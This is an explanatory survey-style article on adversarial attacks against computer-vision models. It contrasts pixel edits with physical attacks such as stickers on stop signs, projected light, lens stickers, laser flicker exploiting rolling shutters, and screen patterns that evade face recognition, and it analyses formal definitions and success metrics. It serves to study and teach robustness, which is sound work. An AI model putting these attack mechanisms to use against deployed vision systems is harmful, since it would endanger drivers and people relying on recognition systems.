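# Digital and physical adversarial examples: how the attacker's place in the imaging pipeline changes what an attack can do

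## How a scene becomes a model's input

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within some limit, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. When the input is an image, a digital (post-capture) attack changes the image data after a camera's sensor has recorded it, and a physical (pre-capture) attack changes the scene, the light or the optics before the sensor records anything. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in their survey, *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*. The imaging pipeline is the chain of lens, sensor and processing that turns light from the scene into the array of numbers the model receives. A physical attack must still work after passing through the whole pipeline, most or all of which a digital attack skips.

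Researchers have attacked stop signs both digitally and physically. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, added a computed pattern to the pixels of a stop sign photograph. The altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person, but a neural network labelled it a yield sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern that looks like graffiti, and a network labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign.

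The attacker who edits the photograph can set every pixel to an exact value, including those in the background. Access is the difficulty because, as Papernot and colleagues note, the attacker would have to change the image that the car uses internally. The attacker who applies the stickers needs no access to the car's computer but loses nearly all of that precision. The camera's distance and angle change as the car approaches, the attacker can't control the background, printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and a change too faint for the sensor to register has no effect.

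Digital adversarial examples came first. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for images with barely visible changes that switched a network's label. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hard to read still left accuracy at about half, while computed changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero. The adversarial images often fooled other networks too, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that simple linear models have the same weakness. Both papers assumed that the attacker could feed data straight into the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead printed altered images, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that many still fooled the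 classifier.

### From light to pixel values

The pipeline starts with the light that reaches the camera, which depends on shadows, glare and rain as well as on the sign. The lens focuses that light onto the sensor, blurs objects that are out of focus, and delivers less light to the sensor's edges than to its middle.

The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements that cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover it with a mosaic of colour filters. In the most common layout, the Bayer pattern, every two-by-two block of pixels has one red filter, one blue and two green, so each pixel records only one colour. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of camera security in autonomous vehicles, describes variants common in cars in which some of the filters are clear and admit all colours. The same sticker can therefore produce different raw readings in a phone camera and a car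 camera.

Each sensor element converts the light that reaches it into electrical charge. This step adds random noise, partly from the electronics and partly because light arrives in discrete photons, and it cuts off any charge beyond what the element can hold. A readout circuit then turns the charge into whole numbers. A typical phone sensor distinguishes 1,024 brightness levels (10 bits), and a larger single-lens reflex camera between 4,096 and 16,384 (12 to 14 bits), according to *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021). Most CMOS sensors, now the usual type, read out line by line, so the top and bottom of a picture record slightly different moments.

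The raw readings then go to the image signal processor (ISP), which turns them into an ordinary colour image. The table lists its usual stages, following Delbracio and colleagues and Li and Li's *FreqAdapt* (2026).

| Stage | What it does | What it discards or alters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correction | Subtracts the reading the sensor gives in darkness, fills in faulty pixels, evens out the lens's brightness | Readings at faulty pixels; relative brightness of centre and edges |
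| Demosaicing | Estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours | Blurs fine patterns and can add false colours |
| Denoising | Smooths out random variation | Fine detail that resembles noise |
| White balance | Rescales red, green and blue so that grey surfaces look grey | The tint of the scene's lighting |
| Colour correction | Converts the sensor's own colours to standard ones with a 3×3 matrix | The sensor's original colour values |
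| Tone mapping and gamma | Fits a wide range of brightness into a narrow one | Distinctions within shadows and highlights |
| Sharpening | Amplifies fine detail | Strengthens noise and can leave halos around edges |
| Compression | Rounds values to 8 bits and usually saves a JPEG file | Small differences in tone; often fine colour detail |

The order of processing steps varies. Some processors remove noise early, some late and some twice. Two manufacturers can also buy the same chip and tune it differently. Phones also merge a burst of frames into one picture, and Delbracio and colleagues describe one widely used method that combines two to eight frames.

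Some of these steps do far more damage than others. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) uses a pipeline in which software could exactly undo the tone mapping and colour correction, so most of the distortion comes from denoising and demosaicing, and some from JPEG compression. But Li and Li count tone mapping among the steps that lose detail. Both can be right, because a smooth brightness curve is reversible until its output is rounded. Reducing 16,384 levels to the 256 per colour in an 8-bit image merges 64 levels into one on average, and a change to the scene that stays within one merged group does not appear in the final image.

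Buckler, Jayasuriya and Sampson (2017) point out in *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* that engineers chose these stages to please human viewers. The resulting images may not be what a model needs. Li and Li built a small processing module for object detection and tested it on night scenes from a Nikon camera. It raised the detection score (mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100) by 1.1 points with ordinary processed images and by 3.1 points with raw sensor data. The difference is modest and comes from one dataset, but it is consistent with the view that the ISP removes information a model could have used. Some recent systems therefore work from raw data, which shortens their pipeline.

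Software then crops the image, resizes it and passes it to the model. Resizing can shrink the image drastically. Papernot and colleagues reduced their traffic-sign images to 32×32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers with three colour values per pixel. In the vehicle systems that Kühr and colleagues review, software also uses each image to adjust the camera's exposure and gain for later ones, so a bright light in one corner of the scene can change the pixel values everywhere else.

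### The model and what the attacker knows of it

A classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. A detector's task is harder because it must locate and label each object in a larger picture. Eykholt and colleagues tested their stickers on classifiers, which received images already cropped to the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a follow-up test in which the same stickers failed to fool the leading detectors of the time, though Eykholt's group later extended the method to a detector. A result for one kind of model therefore may not hold for the other.

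Attacks on both kinds of model usually rely on the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a given label. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that label. If the model gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, the loss for that label is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to lower the loss on correct labels. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise that loss. To find which changes will raise it, the attacker uses the gradient, a list with one entry for each number in the image. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that number increases. For a 32×32 colour image, the list has 3,072 entries, and standard software computes all of them in one pass.

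An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. A white-box attacker has both the weights and the model's structure, while a black-box attacker has neither. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) adds a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the structure but not the weights. Researchers often assume white-box access even when a real attacker might lack it. Eykholt and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's model, and that defences should be tested against a strong attacker.

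Black-box attackers differ in how much of a model's output they can see. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) studies models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The weakest attacker submits images and learns only the answer, "blank" or "filled". A stronger attacker also sees the probabilities, and so can tell whether a small change helped even when the answer stayed the same. An attacker can also train a surrogate model on the target's answers, run a white-box attack on the surrogate, and try the resulting images on the target. This depends on transferability, the extent to which an attack made for one model or camera works on another.

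Papers in the field commonly report two measures of an attack's outcome. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the output changes as the attacker wanted. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still gets right. The two need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and an attack on those 90 makes it mislabel 60. If the attack is untargeted, meaning any wrong label will do, the success rate is 67%. Robust accuracy over all 100 images is 30% if the ten original mistakes remain mistakes, and at most 40% otherwise. If the attack is targeted, meaning the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and it produces that label for 20 images, the success rate is 22% and robust accuracy is unchanged. Usage also differs between papers. Papernot and colleagues reserve "success rate" for the surrogate and report the target's errors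 under "transferability".

### Measuring the size of a change

An attack would be trivial without a limit on how much the attacker could change the image, because the attacker could replace a picture of a stop sign with one of a yield sign. For digital attacks, the limit is usually a perturbation budget, ε, which caps the size of the change as measured by a norm. A norm reduces all the pixel changes to one number, and the choice of norm determines which kinds of change count as small.

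The ballot bubbles make a convenient example because each is a greyscale image of only 2,000 pixels (40×50). In the table, δᵢ is the change to pixel i on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Acharya and colleagues set the budgets so that a person would not notice the change.

| Norm | Definition | Budget | What the budget permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | Largest single change, max \|δᵢ\| | 16/255 | Every pixel may shift by up to 16 of 255 grey levels |
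| l2 | Square root of the summed squares, √(Σδᵢ²) | 2 | Four pixels may go from black to white, or all 2,000 may shift by about 11 levels |
| l1 | Sum of the changes, Σ\|δᵢ\| | 20 | Twenty pixels may go from black to white, or all 2,000 may shift by about 2.5 levels |
| l0 | Number of pixels changed | 1 | One pixel may take any value |

An l∞ budget suits a faint texture spread over the whole image, and an l0 budget suits a few conspicuous dots. Kurakin and colleagues drew this contrast between their printed images, in which every pixel could change slightly, and an attack on face recognition that used printed eyeglass frames, in which only the pixels on the frames could change, but by a large amount. Like the frames, the stickers on the stop sign change only part of the image, but change it a great deal.

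How well a model holds up depends on the attack and the imaging pipeline as well as the budget. In digital tests at the l∞ budget above, Acharya and colleagues ran three attacks that queried one of their models directly, and each left it with a robust accuracy of about 50%. An attack through a surrogate, with the same budget and the same model, left it at 100%. Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, so a high figure may only mean that the attack was weak. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) found that the norms that worked best on digital ballot images differed from those that worked best after printing and scanning.

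All four norms measure changes in an array of pixels, which makes them awkward for measuring changes to a scene. A sticker of fixed size on a sign covers a handful of pixels in the frame when the car is far away and thousands when it is close, so its l0 size grows as the car approaches.

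## One definition for attacks before and after capture

A physical attacker controls pixel values only through the camera, so a definition that covers both digital and physical attacks has to start from what the attacker does.

Let s be the scene and a the attacker's action, such as editing pixels, applying a sticker or switching on a projector. The action comes at some point in the imaging pipeline. Write P₁ for the part of the pipeline before that point and P₂ for the part after it. The model f then receives P₂(a(P₁(s))), and the attacker's problem is:

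find an allowed action a, of size D(a) ≤ ε, such that f(P₂(a(P₁(s)))) is wrong.

Applying this definition to a particular attack requires specifying which actions are allowed, how D measures their size, what P₂ contains and what "wrong" means. Papers often use the same terms but differ on these points.

### The digital case

A digital attacker who edits the finished image acts at the end of the pipeline. P₁ is then the whole pipeline, its output is an ordinary array x, and P₂ does nothing and drops out. If the action is to add a change δ to the pixel values, the problem becomes:

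find δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, such that f(x + δ) is wrong.

The altered pixel values must also stay in their valid range, usually 0 to 1. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) uses this form with the l∞ norm, but maximises the loss on the true label instead of requiring a wrong output. A higher loss does not always mean a wrong output. For example, if the probability of "stop sign" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from about 0.1 to about 0.5, but the label stays the same. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by subtracting the score of the label the attacker wants from the highest score of any other label. The result is negative exactly when the model outputs the wanted label.

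Some papers instead look for the smallest change that succeeds. The size of that change is the smallest budget at which the first version of the problem has a solution. Eykholt and colleagues start from this second version, but in practice they minimise a weighted sum, λ‖δ‖ plus the loss on the label they want. A larger λ favours a smaller change but sets no firm limit on its size.

Software often resizes an image after the attacker has edited it, so P₂ may still contain a step or two. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count resizing and similar preparation as the first stage of the model. Whether P₂ is empty therefore depends partly on where one draws the model's boundary.

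### The physical case

A physical attacker acts before the pipeline begins. P₁ does nothing, P₂ is the entire pipeline, and the problem is:

find an allowed action a, of size D(a) ≤ ε, such that f(P₂(a(s))) is wrong.

*CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) give the formula for an attacker with a projector. The attacker chooses an image x for the projector to display, the light falls on an object, and a camera at position v photographs the object. The photograph is π_c(π_p(x), s, v), where π_p stands for the projector and π_c for the camera. The model never receives x itself.

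The attacker cannot compute a gradient through a real projector, object and camera. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to imitate them, using pairs of projected and photographed images. Han and colleagues build a three-dimensional simulation of the scene from photographs taken at 18 positions. Both groups optimise the pattern on the imitation or simulation, then project it onto the real object. A physical attack can fail because the attacker's version of P₂ is inaccurate, even if the attacker knows the model perfectly.

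Both groups limit the difference between two photographs taken from the same position, one with the attack pattern projected and one under plain grey light. The budget ε therefore applies to what the camera records and only indirectly to what the projector emits. A strong pattern could stay within the budget on dark cloth but exceed it on white paper. The loss that Han and colleagues minimise has one term for the change in the projected image and two for the change in the photographs.

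### A four-pixel example

A made-up model that scores a four-pixel greyscale image shows how much the pipeline can matter. The score is the sum of the pixel values weighted by 3, −1, 1 and −3. The attacker wants to raise the score and may change each pixel by at most ε.

The best digital attack raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others. This change, ε(1, −1, 1, −1), raises the score by 3ε + ε + ε + 3ε = 8ε.

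If the attacker makes the same change to a scene, and the camera blurs the image by averaging pixels 1 and 2, and pixels 3 and 4, the +ε and −ε in each pair cancel. The model receives the original image, so the score does not change.

An attacker who knows about the blur can account for it. After averaging, each pixel in the first pair affects the score with a weight of 1 (the average of 3 and −1), and each pixel in the second pair with a weight of −1. The best change is therefore ε(1, 1, −1, −1), which raises the score by 4ε. Averaging doesn't alter this change, so it also raises the score by 4ε in a digital attack (3ε − ε − ε + 3ε).

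If the output changes when the score rises by more than 0.4, the digital attacker needs an ε above 0.05 and the physical attacker one above 0.1. At an ε of 0.08, for instance, the digital attacker can raise the score by 0.64, which is enough, but the physical attacker can raise it by only 0.32.

The blur completely removes the effect of the digital attack only because the attack is limited in the l∞ norm. The table shows how much the score rises per unit of budget under three norms.

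| Norm | Best digital change, used digitally | Same change through the camera | Best possible through the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| l2 | 4.47 | 0.89 | 2 |
| l1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Under the l1 norm, the best digital change puts the whole budget on one pixel. The blur weakens this change, but no neighboring pixel has an opposite change to cancel it, and it remains the best change through the camera. A similar effect may help explain why the most effective norms changed after printing and scanning in the ballot tests by Kamal and colleagues. Real cameras and models are not linear like the ones in this example, so it illustrates a mechanism but does not predict actual losses.

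### Manufacturing and re-sampling

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World: A Survey*, reviewed over 100 studies and proposed a formula meant to cover both kinds of attack:

x_adv = x + R(M(δ), c), such that f(x_adv) ≠ y and ‖x_adv‖_ℵ < ε.

Here x is the clean image, y its true label and δ the pattern the attacker has computed. M is manufacturing, which turns the pattern into something physical, such as a print or a beam of light. Its quality depends on the technique and the material. A high-resolution printer keeps more of the pattern than a low-resolution one, and smooth art paper takes ink better than rougher paper. R is re-sampling, in which a camera turns the physical pattern back into pixels. The condition c covers whatever affects re-sampling, including lighting, weather, distance and angle, and can take infinitely many values. If M and R leave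 δ unchanged, the formula reduces to x + δ, the digital case.

In practice, both steps change δ. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared digital patches with their printed versions and found that 99.34% of pixels differed on average. This figure counts every difference, however slight, so it does not measure how much of a pattern's effect survived. Re-sampling also adds variation. In consecutive images from one stereo camera, 89.69% of pixels differed.

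The last part of the formula is the naturalness limit, in which ℵ measures how natural the example looks to people. This measure replaces the small norm used in the digital case. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that a physical change has to be large enough to survive manufacturing and re-sampling, so they allow visible changes that are not conspicuous. They do not say how to compute ℵ, which depends on human judgement.

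#### The limit applies to the wrong thing

The formula applies the limit to the whole example, x_adv, but the accompanying text applies it to δ. If ℵ were replaced with an ordinary norm, the formula would restrict the picture's brightness, so an unaltered photograph of a snowy street could fail and a black frame would always pass. With a true measure of naturalness, limiting the whole example makes sense, but it no longer rules out swapping the stop sign for a natural yield sign.

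In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) look for the δ with the smallest l2 norm and separately require the whole example to satisfy a set of rules, g(x + δ) ≤ b. They designed this approach for data such as loan applications, in which an altered debt-to-income ratio might be implausible even if the change is small. The approach would also suit the stop sign, with one limit on the area of the stickers and another on how odd the finished sign looks.

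#### Patches cover and light multiplies

The formula adds the attacker's pattern to the clean image, but an opaque patch replaces what is behind it. *CertMask* (2025), a defence against patches, uses a mask instead:

x′ = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x.

The mask r is 1 at every pixel inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, z is the content of the patch, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A mid-grey patch sets every pixel it covers to 0.5, whatever was there before. To get the same result by addition, the attacker would have to add 0.3 where the background is 0.2 and subtract 0.4 where it is 0.9. The attacker can do this for one known photograph x with δ = r ⊙ (z − x), but the same printed patch requires a different δ when the background changes.

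The mask also changes the limit on the attack. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) notes that there is no bound on how far the pixels inside the patch may change. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes patches as a special case of an l0 limit, though patches are much more restricted. In a 32×32 image, a 5×5 patch has 784 possible positions, but there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose any 25 pixels.

How much projected light changes a pixel also depends on the surface and on the light already there. Han and colleagues simulate this by multiplying the incoming light by the surface's reflectance, adding the ambient light, applying the camera's gamma curve and cutting off any value above 1. If the projector delivers 0.5 units of light, a surface that reflects 80% returns 0.4 and one that reflects 10% returns 0.05. The gamma curve then makes the same added light change a dark pixel more than a bright one. With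 a gamma of 2, which amounts to taking a square root, an extra 0.05 units of light raises a dark pixel from 0.20 to 0.30 but a bright one only from 0.80 to 0.83. A pixel already at 1 does not change, because of the cutoff.

These problems arise because the formula passes only the attacker's pattern through the camera and adds the result to a clean picture, whereas a real camera photographs the sign and the sticker together. The two procedures give the same result when the light simply adds up and the camera responds to it linearly, like the averaging camera above, but not in general. The clean image x should also depend on c, since an unaltered sign looks different at dusk too. Zhu and colleagues avoid the sum by writing x_adv = A(x, p, τ), where A is any procedure that combines an image x with a patch p under physical conditions τ. Writing R(a(s), c), with manufacturing included in the action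 a, is a fuller fix. This is the physical case given earlier, with R in place of P₂ and the condition c made explicit.

### One condition, the average or every condition

Wang, Liu and colleagues do not say for which conditions c the output must be wrong. Read literally, their formula counts an attack as a success if it works at a single distance and angle. Eykholt and colleagues tested a sticker design that imitated graffiti, and it made the model output the attacker's intended speed limit at 10 of 15 combinations of distance and angle. This design succeeded if an attack has to work in only one condition or in a majority of them, but failed if it has to work in all of them. A majority may be the relevant standard for a car that takes a vote over several frames.

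A single paper can use more than one standard for success. Han and colleagues define their goal as fooling every classifier from every viewpoint, but they minimise a loss averaged over viewpoints and report the share of combinations that succeeded. In tests with five scenes, three classifiers and 20 new viewpoints per scene, that share was 74.89% when any other label counted and 32.00% when the attack had to produce a particular label, so the attack often worked without meeting their definition. They also judge success by the label alone. Li and colleagues also require the change in the photograph to stay within the limit, which is closer to the problem as both groups state it.

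Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, measured the gap between average success and the strictest standard, success on every version of an image, in a digital experiment. They used six versions of each image: the original, two flipped copies, and copies with altered brightness, altered gamma and a different crop. They optimised perturbations for the average over all six, as in expectation over transformation (EOT), a common method for making physical attacks. Against one model, these perturbations succeeded on 85.05% of the individual versions but fooled the model on all six for only 55.88% of images. If the failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 38%, so they must have clustered on certain images. Giving more weight to whichever versions were hardest to attack raised the all-six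 figure to 60.03% and the average to 85.65%.

Two attacks that raise the score by the same average amount can also differ in how often they work. Suppose the camera in the four-pixel example blurs half of its frames and leaves the others sharp. The change ε(1, −1, 1, −1) raises the score by 8ε in sharp frames and has no effect on it in blurred ones, while ε(1, 1, −1, −1) raises it by 4ε in both. Both average 4ε, the highest average possible, so an attacker who maximises the average score has no reason to prefer either. If the output changes at 0.4 and ε is 0.12, the first works in half of the frames and the second in all of them. If ε is 0.08, the first still works in half of the frames, but the second works in none.

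### What counts as a wrong output

"Wrong" has at least five meanings in this literature. In the table, x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, y(·) is the true label, and t is a label the attacker chose.

| Meaning | Test | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the original's true label | f(x′) ≠ y(x) | Includes mistakes the model was already making |
| Away from the earlier output | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Includes changes from a wrong label to the right one |
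| Away from the altered input's true label | f(x′) ≠ y(x′) | Someone has to label the altered input |
| To a chosen target | f(x′) = t | Leaves out every other error |
| Missing box (detectors only) | No sufficiently confident box with the right label matches the object | Leaves out false boxes elsewhere |

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, compare the first three definitions and recommend the third, because only that one guarantees that a successful attack makes the model wrong. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the first because true labels for altered inputs are usually unavailable. All three definitions agree if the model classified the original input correctly and the attack doesn't change the true label.

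It is usually safe to assume that a faint digital perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, but a physical attack may change it. If a poster of a yield sign completely covers a stop sign, "yield" is an error by the first test and the correct answer by the third. In both settings, it also matters whether the model classified the original correctly. Eykholt and colleagues therefore count an attack as a success only where the model correctly labels a clean sign photographed from the same distance and angle.

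Papers on the same kind of attack can still use different tests. *CertMask* compares the model's output with the true label, while *Concept-Based Masking* compares it with the model's original prediction. Under the second test, a defence works if it restores that prediction, even if the prediction was wrong.

The "true label" in *VIPA* is also an earlier output. Han and colleagues photograph each object under grey light from several viewpoints and take the label that a given classifier outputs most often. They do this because the classifiers differ on similar categories, such as "wall clock" and "analog clock". But if a classifier outputs "analog clock" from most positions and "wall clock" from one, that position could count as a success without any attack. This may have inflated the 74.89% figure. It is less likely to have affected the 32.00% figure, because there the attack had to produce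 a specified label.

An attack's success rate can change considerably depending on whether any wrong label counts as success or only the one the attacker chose. When Eykholt and colleagues altered the arrow on a right-turn sign, the model output their target label, "stop", from 11 of 15 positions and a different wrong label from the other four. The success rate is therefore 73% for the chosen target and 100% for any error. An untargeted error could be just as serious for a driver as a targeted one.

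A detector needs its own test because it outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Zhu and colleagues train their patch partly to lower the average confidence, so that the detector misses objects. They measure the result by mean average precision, but this score also falls when boxes are misplaced or false, and both happened in their simulated driving scenes. A reader therefore cannot tell from a lower score how many objects the detector missed. Comparing the optimised patch with a plain one at least separates the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the object. On one standard set of photographs, the average score across three detectors was 54.24 out of 100 with a plain grey patch and 28.32 with the optimised one.

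### Attacks in the problem space

Pierazzi and colleagues reached a similar general definition by studying malicious software. They distinguish the feature space, which contains the numbers a model receives, from the problem space, which contains the actual objects, such as programs, documents or printed images. A feature-space attack changes the numbers directly, while a problem-space attack changes the object, which a mapping φ then turns into numbers. For a physical attack on a camera, φ corresponds to the imaging pipeline.

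Their own attack adds pieces of code from harmless Android apps to a malicious app so that a malware detector classifies it as harmless. They set four kinds of constraint instead of a single budget ε, and also allow for side effects. The table applies these ideas to their app and to the stickers on a stop sign.

| Element | Malicious app | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Add code, remove nothing | Apply stickers to the sign, leave the background alone |
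| Preserved meaning | The app still does its harm | People still recognise a stop sign |
| Plausibility | The app resembles a genuine one and runs | The stickers resemble graffiti |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The added code survives tools that remove unused code | The effect survives the camera's processing |
| Side effects | The added code brings unwanted features with it | The stickers add edges and reflections |

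This scheme separates plausibility from preserving the meaning, which the naturalness limit ℵ combines. A yield sign in place of a stop sign is plausible but changes the meaning. Bright random squares around the edge of a stop sign look implausible, though the sign still means the same thing.

Some parts, such as robustness to preprocessing, fit images less well. Pierazzi and colleagues define this robustness as A(T(z)) = T(z), where z is the original object, T the attacker's changes and A a processing step. Processing must therefore leave the altered object unchanged. Almost no photograph would pass, since JPEG compression alone changes many pixel values. For images, it is enough that the model's output is still wrong after processing.

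Side effects add a term, η, so the model receives x + δ + η instead of the intended x + δ. In software, η comes from the additional changes needed to keep a program valid. Pierazzi and colleagues set η to zero for digital images and for an attack on face recognition that uses printed eyeglass frames. Zero seems too low for the frames, given how much printing alters a pattern. η could also include the changes caused by printing and photography.

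*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) also places printed patches in the problem space, alongside altered PDF files and Android apps. Its version of the problem minimises the number of transformations. That number is a poor measure of the size of a sticker attack, because a sticker that hides a single letter and a sticker that hides the whole sign each count as one transformation.

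Pierazzi and colleagues also prove two results about how the spaces relate. First, a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding limits. For images, this is because if a sticker fools the model, a digital attacker could enter the same pixel values that the camera produced. Second, a feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space one if the attacker can produce every allowed change in the numbers through some valid change to the object. An attacker who edits pixels can do this, but one who works through a camera usually can't. In the four-pixel example, the camera always outputs equal values within each pair, so no change to the scene can deliver ε(1, −1, 1, −1) to the model.

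A model that resists digital attacks does not necessarily resist physical ones. The first result assumes that the digital limit allows every image the physical attacker can produce, and the usual budgets do not. A black sticker on a white letter of a sign can change pixels by most of the available range, far more than an l∞ budget of 16/255 allows, so a model could withstand every digital attack within that budget and still misread the sign.

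## Where digital ends and physical begins

Some attacks are hard to classify as digital or physical. An attacker can show a computed pattern to a camera on a phone screen, or use radio waves to alter the electrical charge inside a sensor. Researchers label such attacks inconsistently because they use "digital" and "physical" to answer three separate questions:

- At what stage of the imaging pipeline does the attacker act?
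- What carries the perturbation (ink, light, radio waves or bits)?
- How did the researchers test the attack (with real equipment or in software)?

An attack can be physical by one of these standards and digital by another. For example, a printed patch is a physical object, but some researchers test one only by pasting its image into photographs.

The most useful way to classify attacks is by stage, meaning the first point in the pipeline where the attack changes the signal. In the earlier notation, this is the boundary between P₁ and P₂. The stage determines which parts of the pipeline the perturbation must survive, and it affects how finely the attacker can control the image and which defences can work.

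| Attack | Carrier | Where the signal first changes | What the perturbation must still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a phone screen | Light from a display | In the scene | Lens, sensor, data link, ISP, resizing |
| Sticker on the lens | Ink on clear film | At the lens | Lens, sensor, data link, ISP, resizing |
| Flickering laser aimed at the camera | Light | At the lens | Lens, sensor, data link, ISP, resizing |
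| Interference with a CCD sensor | Radio waves | In the sensor, after exposure | Amplifier, digitisation, data link, ISP, resizing |
| Interference with the data link | Radio waves | Between sensor and processor | ISP, resizing |
| Device attached to the data link | Electrical signals | Between sensor and processor | ISP, resizing |
| Web page that an agent reads by screenshot | Bits | In the page | Page rendering, screenshot, resizing |
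| Edited image file | Bits | After the ISP | Sometimes resizing |

The medium that carries an attack does not reliably indicate where the attack enters the imaging pipeline. Radio waves can act inside the sensor or on the data link, while attacks that use ink or either of two kinds of light all take the same path through the camera.

### Light that enters through the lens

*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called DiPA ("Digital-Physical Adversarial Attacks"). An authorised user holds a phone near the mouth, and the pattern on its screen prevents a face-recognition camera from identifying them. Such cameras convert a face into a list of numbers and compare it with a stored list. The researchers could not inspect the commercial camera's model, so they used three surrogate models to search for a pattern that would change the face's list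 as much as possible.

In DiPA, the attacker can set every pixel on the screen and switch patterns instantly, without worrying about how a printer reproduces colours. Classed by stage, it is still an ordinary physical attack, because light from the screen goes through the same lens, sensor and ISP as light from a printed patch.

A screen does not seem to remove the camera's limits. Designers of printed patches often penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the patterns smoother. Leonenkova and colleagues argue that this matters less on a screen, but their smoothed patches succeeded against the real camera in 56% of trials, compared with 48% without the penalty. Patches from three earlier methods, also shown on a phone, succeeded in 24% to 28%. Each method had 125 trials with five volunteers, so the gap between the smoothed and unsmoothed patches amounts to ten trials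 and may be chance. The advantage over the earlier methods is larger, and covering part of the face does not explain it, because the camera still recognised people who held up a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern.

A sticker on the lens leaves the scene alone and alters every picture the camera takes. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on transparent film and placed it over a lens. The dots are far too close to be in focus, so each opaque dot appears in the image as a blurred, translucent spot. The formula resembles the one for an opaque patch, but the mask can take values between 0 and 1:

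x′ = (1 − α) ⊙ x + α ⊙ γ.

Here γ is the colour of the spot and α is its opacity, which is highest at the centre and falls towards the edge. If a black spot has an α of 0.3 at its centre, a pixel there with a value of 0.8 becomes 0.56, and one with a value of 0.2 becomes 0.14.

Li and colleagues photographed scenes with and without real dots and adjusted the formula until it reproduced the difference. They then fixed the size, opacity and blur of the spots, since a printed dot allows little choice in these. The attacker could use up to ten dots and choose a position and one of ten colours for each. Each dot therefore has three adjustable values, two coordinates and a colour, so the attacker sets at most 30 values, compared with the 3,072 a digital attacker can set in a 32×32 colour image. The dots also cannot produce the fine patterns typical of digital attacks.

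The sticker adds the same spots to every image, so it also has to work on every view of the target object. But the spots keep their size and place in the frame as the object moves, whereas a sticker on a road sign looks smaller from farther away. In tests with a real sticker and camera, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label about half of the time, averaged over five pairs of object and target label. In a simulation on a standard collection of photographs, with 50 randomly chosen target labels, the average was 33%. The simulation used the fitted formula, so its realism depends on how well that formula describes a real lens.

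*Adversarial Camera Patch* (Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reduced the attacker's choices further, to a single translucent stripe across the image. Seven numbers describe the stripe: two for position, one for width, one for transparency and three for colour. It misled object detectors in 88% of outdoor tests, and in 78% and 96% of tests under two indoor set-ups. It worked in a range of colours, so some of the effect may come from having any stripe across the object rather than from careful optimisation.

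A laser can create stripes in an image without a sticker, because most CMOS sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads out rows in sequence. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) aimed a flickering laser at the camera, so that each flash brightened only the rows collecting light at that moment. The exposures of neighbouring rows overlap, so the attacker cannot mark just one row. If ten rows are collecting light at any one time, even the shortest flash marks about ten.

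The attacker can control the height and number of the bands but not their positions. Placing a band over a particular object would require knowing when the camera starts each frame, and Köhler and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the camera's output. The bands therefore land at random vertical positions and may drift from frame to frame. The attacker also cannot optimise the attack against a model in the usual way. An earlier rolling-shutter attack gave the attacker more control because the researchers controlled the lighting of an enclosed scene with a single object.

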